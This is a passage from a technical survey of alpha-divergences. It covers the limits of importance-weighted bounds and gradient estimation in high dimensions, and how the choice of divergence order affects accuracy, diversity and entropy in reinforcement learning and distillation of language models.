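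In higher dimensions, sampling can no longer reach the exact bound. Suppose the squared distance is 1,000, which happens when each of 1,000 coordinates is off by one standard deviation. The usual bound falls 500 nats short of ln Z, and the exact order-1/2 bound falls 250 nats short. The average of 1,000 weights cannot exceed the largest weight, whose logarithm is on average 397 below ln Z, so the bound computed from 1,000 samples falls at least 397 nats short at every positive order. Daudel and colleagues prove more generally that one weight dominates the others unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, under assumptions that make the logarithms of the weights roughly normal. They conclude that in this regime both their bound and the importance-weighted bound are of limited interest.

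Estimating the gradient of the power divergence itself avoids the bias, because this divergence depends on an average of (p/q)^α without an outer logarithm and so has an unbiased estimate. Geffner and Domke (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, tested this on a case that should be easy. The target was a standard normal distribution in 8, 32 or 128 dimensions, and Q was a normal distribution with independent coordinates whose standard deviations started at 2. The family contains the target, so every order has the same best fit, and any failure comes from the optimisation. The algorithm ran for 1,000 steps with up to 10,000 samples per step, and Geffner and Domke tuned the step size separately for each setting.

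At order 0, the method converged in about 30 steps in every dimension tested. At order 1.5, it failed to converge in 32 dimensions, even with 10,000 samples. In 128 dimensions, it barely moved at orders 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, the only other orders tested.

Geffner and Domke attribute the failures to a low signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the mean squared length of its estimate. When the coordinates are independent under both distributions, the ratio at order 0 does not depend on the dimension. At any other order, every coordinate that does not yet match the target multiplies the ratio by a factor below 1. At order 0.4, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the factor is 0.838 per coordinate. In 128 dimensions the ratio is about 10^(−10), compared with 1/3 at order 0, and raising it to 1/3 would take about four billion samples per step.

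This problem cannot be detected from the variance of the gradient alone. In 128 dimensions at order 0.4, the variance is small, but the true gradient is smaller still. At orders above 1/2, the variance can also be infinite, because the mean square of (p/q)^α is the affinity at order 2α, which is infinite when Q is too narrow. Starting with a wide Q avoids the infinite variance but not the exponential loss of signal.

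Geffner and Domke found the same pattern on real posteriors when they fitted Bayesian logistic regressions at orders from 0 to 0.3. With 4 unknown coefficients, every order converged with any number of samples. With 14, order 0.3 needed at least 1,000 samples per step, and with about 40, the optimisation made almost no progress at any positive order. They also report that in high dimensions, biased methods often return the reverse KL fit whatever order the user requests. A user could therefore compare several orders, see no difference, and wrongly conclude that the order does not matter for that posterior.

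### Proposed remedies

Some remedies improve the gradient estimates. Geffner and Domke, and Daudel and colleagues, use a technique called double reparameterisation, which rewrites the gradient so that its noise vanishes when Q equals the target. In Geffner and Domke's tests it always beat the simpler estimator, sometimes even when it used one sample and the simpler estimator used a hundred. However, the results in 128 dimensions already include this improvement.

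Daudel and colleagues also find a reason to prefer orders strictly between 0 and 1 to the importance-weighted bound at order 1. As the number of samples K grows in a fixed dimension, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient for Q shrinks like 1/√K at order 1 and grows like √K at the intermediate orders. (They define this ratio as the mean divided by the standard deviation, so its scale differs from Geffner and Domke's.) The ratio shrinks at order 1 because, with many samples, the bound is close to ln Z for every Q, which leaves little signal for improving Q. At intermediate orders, the gap between the bound and ln Z still depends on Q. The result is for large K, however, and Li and Turner's order-1/2 autoencoders, trained with five samples, did worse than those at order 1.

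Another remedy is to keep reverse KL, which is easy to optimise, and enlarge the family. In the correlated example, a normal distribution with a free correlation contains the posterior, so reverse KL recovers it exactly with one more parameter. In d dimensions, a full covariance matrix adds d(d − 1)/2 parameters, or about half a million for 1,000 coordinates. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* cites work by Dhaka and co-authors, who argue that in high dimensions a richer family improves the results more easily than some alternative divergences do. Even with a larger family, if all its members are symmetric and the posterior is skewed, the fit may be able to match the posterior's peak or its mean, but not both.

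## What does the order do when language models are trained?

Several kinds of language model training involve a KL divergence. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text by minimising log loss, and therefore forward KL. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's output probabilities, and its standard loss is forward KL from the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model (the policy) writes its own responses, and each update makes those with higher reward more probable. Developers often add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Maximising reward with this penalty amounts to minimising a reverse KL.

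In this section, P is the target (the teacher, or a distribution over good responses) and Q is the model in training.

### The reverse KL in reinforcement learning

Let B be the starting model, and let the reward v be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With a penalty of strength β, the policy Q maximises

E_Q[v] − β KL(Q‖B)

The identity linking a KL penalty to a reverse KL objective also applies here, with B as the prior and −v/β as the training loss. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising reverse KL to a target P_β with probabilities proportional to B × e^(v/β). *Whatever Remains Must Be True* reproduces this argument from work by Korbak and co-authors.

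As the penalty weight β falls toward 0, P_β approaches the filtered starting model, which is B with its wrong responses removed and the rest rescaled. If B is right 10% of the time, P_β gives wrong responses a total probability of 77% at β = 1 and 0.04% at β = 0.1. The filtered model can still give every correct response that B could, in the same relative proportions. When β is exactly 0, the filtered model is no longer the only optimum, because any policy that always answers correctly earns the full reward, even if it gives the same response every time.

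Forward KL can use the same target. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a developer samples responses from B, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with log loss.

### How the order reweights responses

The gradient of the power divergence covers both KLs and everything between them. Differentiating the affinity with respect to the policy's parameters gives (1 − α) E_Q[(p/q)^α ∇ ln q], and dividing by −α(1 − α) gives

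∇A_α(P‖Q) = −(1/α) E_Q[(p/q)^α ∇ ln q]

The average of ∇ ln q under Q is zero, so an algorithm can subtract any constant from the weight. Subtracting 1 gives each response an effective reward of ((p/q)^α − 1)/α. This reward is p/q − 1 at order 1 and tends to ln(p/q) as the order falls to 0. The table gives the reward for four kinds of response.

| Order | 100 times too rare | Right frequency | 100 times too common | Impossible under the target |
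|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward KL) | 99 | 0 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0 | −1.8 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0 | −3.7 | −10 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 0 | −4.5 | −100 |
| 0 (reverse KL) | 4.6 | 0 | −4.6 | −∞ |

At high orders, the largest rewards go to good responses to which the policy gives too little probability. At low orders, the penalty for wrong responses is larger than any difference in reward among correct ones, and the update is almost the same as plain reward maximisation.

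*Whatever Remains Must Be True* also splits the divergence into two parts when the target excludes wrong responses. Let m be the probability that the policy answers correctly, and let Q′ be the policy restricted to correct responses. In the convention used here,

A_α(P‖Q) = (1 − m^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)) + m^(1−α) A_α(P‖Q′)

The first term measures errors, and the second measures how unevenly the policy treats the correct responses. At order 1 the error term is only −ln m, but as the order falls to 0 it grows like (1 − m)/α and outweighs the second term. Suppose two correct answers are equally likely under the target. One policy gives them 0.33 each and errs 34% of the time. Another gives them 0.8 and 0.1 and errs 10% of the time. At order 1 the even policy has the lower divergence (0.42 against 0.57). The accurate policy has the lower divergence at order 1/2 (0.58 against 0.75) and at order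 0.1 (1.33 against 3.47).

### Accuracy and coverage in theorem proving

In alpha-DPG, the method built on this gradient, α is the exponent on the policy, so α = 0 is forward KL, while *APO* has forward KL at α = 1. The orders below are all exponents on the target.

The researchers tested alpha-DPG on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained on about 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200. Their main baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. For each model, they estimated the chance of solving a problem in one attempt and in 256 attempts. They also measured the entropy of the proof steps, or tactics, across each problem's 256 proofs.

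| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 | Entropy of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| Order 1 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| Order 0.75 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| Order 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 2.62 |
| Order 0.25 | 64.8% | 86.5% | 2.52 |
| Order 0.1 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 |
| Order 0.01 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 1.70 |
| Order 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |
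| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| GRPO, penalty β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |

Lowering the order raises accuracy on single attempts but reduces diversity. The accuracy trend is clear, but the trend in coverage, the share of problems solved in 256 attempts, rests on few problems. Coverage ranges from 81.0% to 88.5%, a difference of fifteen problems, and each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The model trained with the best order solves four more problems than the starting model.

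A GRPO variant that gives extra reward for unlikely correct responses performed about the same as order 0.1, solving 67.7% of problems in one attempt and 86.0% within 256 attempts.

The last row also complicates the explanation that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it minimises reverse KL. By the identity above, the GRPO run with a substantial penalty minimises reverse KL to a well-defined target, yet it kept as much diversity as order 1. The table's other GRPO run, which has no penalty and no such target, lost far more diversity.

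None of these policies came close to the target, which is always correct, so the differences between them reflect the path training took over its 200 steps at least as much as where each divergence has its minimum. The researchers leave this question open and suggest testing it by lowering the order from a high starting value during training.

Alpha-DPG also does not follow the exact gradient at high orders. The ratio p/q is calculated over a whole response, so an average difference of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens makes the ratio about 22,000. Training was unstable at orders of about 0.5 and above until the researchers capped the weight. At order 1, the cap takes effect when a response is more than 11 times less likely under the model than under the target, which removes much of the incentive to recover neglected proofs.

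### An experiment in which the order made no difference

*APO* applies the power divergence to a small set of responses instead of to everything the model could write. For each problem, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) writes eight responses, and a checker marks each right or wrong. Each response's target probability grows exponentially with its standardised reward. If only one response is correct, its target probability is 0.75, and each of the others has 0.036.

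The author compared three ways of setting the order on mathematics problems of medium difficulty. One kept it at 0.6. Another started near 0.9 and moved towards 0.35 only while the model was confident and improving. The third adjusted the order so that about half of the eight responses contributed effectively to the gradient. All three ended with a mean reward of 0.6 to 0.7, as did two existing algorithms, one of which uses forward KL. The author concludes that the divergence had limited impact on this task.

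The design makes this result unsurprising. The method compares the policy with the version of itself that wrote the responses, and the printed algorithm makes one update before resetting that reference. The policy's distribution over the eight responses is therefore uniform at each update. Since the rewards take only two values, the order changes how much each problem counts but not the direction of its gradient. At order 0.9, a problem with one correct response out of eight counts 3.4 times as much as one with four correct. At order 0.35, it counts 2.0 times as much. This argument does not explain the paper's other finding, that orders below about 0.3 made the model's entropy collapse without raising the reward.

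### The entropy of a student

Distillation usually compares the student and the teacher one token at a time, given the text so far, which is called the context. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove an exact relation between forward KL and the student's entropy. A language model computes a score z, called a logit, for each token and makes q proportional to e^z. If the student multiplies all its logits by 1 + ε, the forward KL in a context changes at the rate E_Q[z] − E_P[z]. The last layer of a language model can rescale every logit at once, so at a stationary point these rates must average to zero over the contexts. And since ln q equals z minus a constant, in each context

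H(Q) − H(P) = KL(P‖Q) + E_P[z] − E_Q[z]

Averaging over contexts cancels the last two terms:

average H(Q) = average H(P) + average KL(P‖Q)

Under forward KL, the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's average entropy by exactly the divergence that training cannot remove. For example, suppose a teacher predicts heads with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.5 in another, equally common one, and the student must make the same prediction in both. Minimizing forward KL gives a prediction of 0.7, whose entropy of 0.611 is the sum of the teacher's average entropy, 0.509, and the remaining KL, 0.102. Minimizing reverse KL gives 0.75, whose entropy of 0.562 is lower but still above the teacher's average.

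The right-hand side of the identity is also the average log loss, so the entropy of a fully trained model should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman call the teacher in this case the implicit distribution behind the text. They checked the prediction on two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. It held closely on the data each model was last trained on, even though developers usually stop pretraining before convergence.

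At another order α, the same argument compares the student with the hybrid distribution proportional to p^α q^(1−α) and weights each context by its affinity. The hybrid can have much lower entropy than the teacher, so the identity gives no guarantee relative to the teacher at orders below 1.

For reverse KL, Zucchet and Linderman rely mainly on simulations. Their toy student is a single linear layer that predicts one of 64 tokens from a random vector representing the context. Reverse KL usually pushed the student's entropy below the teacher's. The student's entropy rose instead when there were too many contexts to fit or when the teacher spread its probability over many tokens.

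They then varied the loss between the two KLs. Early in training, the student's entropy changed smoothly as the loss varied, but at convergence it dropped abruptly. They used the Jensen–Shannon family, not the alpha family, so the result does not establish whether an alpha-divergence would produce the same drop, or at which order. A jump is plausible, since the best fit of a single normal to two peaks also jumped along the alpha path, at an order of about 0.115.

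In real language models the change was milder. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, by self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information about the task. In their main runs on chemistry questions, entropy fell smoothly as the loss moved towards reverse KL and collapsed at reverse KL itself. It also collapsed under a Jensen–Shannon loss when the teacher was the current student instead of a slowly updated average of past versions. As long as entropy did not collapse, these choices changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

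### The direction of KL and the source of the text

Distillation also requires choosing the text on which to compare the two models. Over whole responses, forward KL splits into token-level forward KLs on text the teacher generated, and reverse KL splits into token-level reverse KLs on text the student generated. Most papers use one of these pairings, but at the token level either direction can be used with any text.

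*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations by distilling Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion. The table gives the accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, with the 4-billion-parameter teacher.

| Text written by | Length of training text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 128 tokens | 37.7% | 41.3% |
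| Student | 128 tokens | 34.3% | 42.7% |
| Teacher | 4,096 tokens | 42.1% | 43.5% |
| Student | 4,096 tokens | 46.4% | 47.4% |

Reverse KL did best in every comparison, by 8.3 points on short student text but by only about 1 point on long text. At the longer length, switching from the teacher's text to the student's added about 4 points. Reverse KL also reduced the student's entropy almost to zero at that length, and the student's answers averaged 8,189 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, compared with 2,031 under forward KL.

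The ranking changed when the students were trained further with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. After long training on student text, the reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. The initial gap is uncertain, because these figures come from training curves and the final evaluation in the table put the two students within a point of each other before reinforcement learning. The opposite directions of change are less uncertain. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to entropy, because a policy that almost always writes the same thing explores little. With the larger teacher and short text, the forward-KL student only caught up, and both students ended near 36%.

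Zucchet and Linderman ran a similar comparison with a student of the same size and found that the direction of KL affected entropy two to three times as much as the source of the text did. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, so the low entropy of students trained this way comes from the reverse KL that is usually used with it.

A change to the training schedule had a larger effect than both choices. Zhao and colleagues started reverse-KL distillation with short text and lengthened it only while the entropy stayed above a threshold. This raised MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 61.4% with the smaller teacher and from 46.8% to 60.7% with the larger one. Reversing the KL gained at most 8.8 points, compared with about 14 here. The gain from the schedule was far smaller on other tests, and the average over four benchmarks rose by 3.6 points.

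### Order 1/2 in self-distillation

When the teacher in self-distillation has seen the solution, it can be certain of a token that the student could not have guessed. Suppose the teacher gives a token probability 0.9 and the student gives it 0.0001. Forward KL weights that token's gradient by the teacher's probability, 0.9. At order 1/2, the weight is proportional to the geometric mean √(pq), which is 0.0095. Reverse KL weights it by q ln(p/q), which is 0.0009. Order 1/2 therefore pushes the student less towards tokens it considers nearly impossible than forward KL does.

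In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, Jukić and Titov (2026) use this property deliberately. Their loss is 1 minus the affinity at order 1/2. They also penalise the student for drifting from a recent copy of itself, and use the K-FAC optimiser, which scales each update by its estimated effect on the student's predictions. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and tested it on four other mathematics benchmarks, where it averaged 51.9% before this training.

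| Loss | Loss alone | With drift penalty and K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 43.8% | 50.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon, equal weights | 51.8% | 56.1% |
| Order 1/2 | 52.4% | 60.5% |

On its own, order 1/2 scored 8.6 points higher than forward KL but only 0.5 higher than the starting model, a difference within the variation between runs. The order prevented harm, but improving on the starting model also required the other two components. Those components added 6.8 points to forward KL but did not raise it above the starting model, so they do not account for the full gain either.

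Reverse KL alone scored 44.4%, about as badly as forward KL. Performance on these benchmarks was best in the middle of the range, whereas theorem proving showed a steady trade-off. Every loss raised accuracy on held-out problems from the training source, from 61.4% to between 80% and 84%, and the harm appeared only on problems from other sources.

Forward KL fails here because it trains the student to cover the teacher's distribution, which is narrow because the teacher is given the answer. Covering it therefore concentrates the student's probability. Jukić and Titov found that forward KL quickly moved this probability onto the teacher's first choice at the positions where the starting model had been most uncertain. The student's sampled solutions then often agreed on the same wrong answer. This is consistent with the entropy identity, which compares the student with its teacher, not with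 the starting model.

### Mixing the student with the teacher

Another way to avoid extreme ratios is to compare the teacher with a blend of the two models. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AMiD*, define a blend R whose probabilities are proportional to

(0.1 p^k + 0.9 q^k)^(1/k)

This is the power mean from the rule for the best prediction, applied to one teacher and one student. Their parameter α sets the exponent of the mean, k = (1 − α)/2, not the order of the loss. The blend is an ordinary mixture at k = 1 and approaches a geometric mean as k falls to 0. The ratio p/r is at most 10 at k = 1 and 3.1 at k = 3, but it is unbounded for the geometric mean. For every k, the loss is zero only when the student equals the teacher.

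The teacher was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it was distilled into a student version with 0.1 billion. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers, averaged over five test sets. The teacher scored 23.3.

| Blend | Forward KL from the teacher | Reverse KL to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None (student alone) | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Geometric mean (k → 0) | 18.2 | 3.9 |
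| Ordinary mixture (k = 1) | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| k = 2 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| k = 3 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Without a blend, reverse KL scored 3.9 points better than forward KL. With k = 2, the direction of the KL made little difference. Much of reverse KL's advantage in this experiment may therefore have come from avoiding very large ratios, which a suitable blend also avoids.

Their best result, 23.4, used another divergence with k = 3. The same divergence scored 21.8 without a blend. Other changes had effects of similar size. Without a blend, that divergence scored 19.3 when the student trained on a fixed dataset and 21.8 when it trained on a mix that included its own text. A student with 0.8 billion parameters scored 24.9.

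The best shape also varied between models. When Shin and colleagues distilled a Gemma model from 7 to 2 billion parameters, the student trained with the ordinary mixture solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The student trained without a blend solved 24.3%, and the best of the five other shapes gave 24.9%. With a Qwen2 student, the ordinary mixture gave 35.6%, compared with 33.1% for no blend and 36.2% for the best other shape. Reporting the best of five shapes favours the new method over baselines that had only one.
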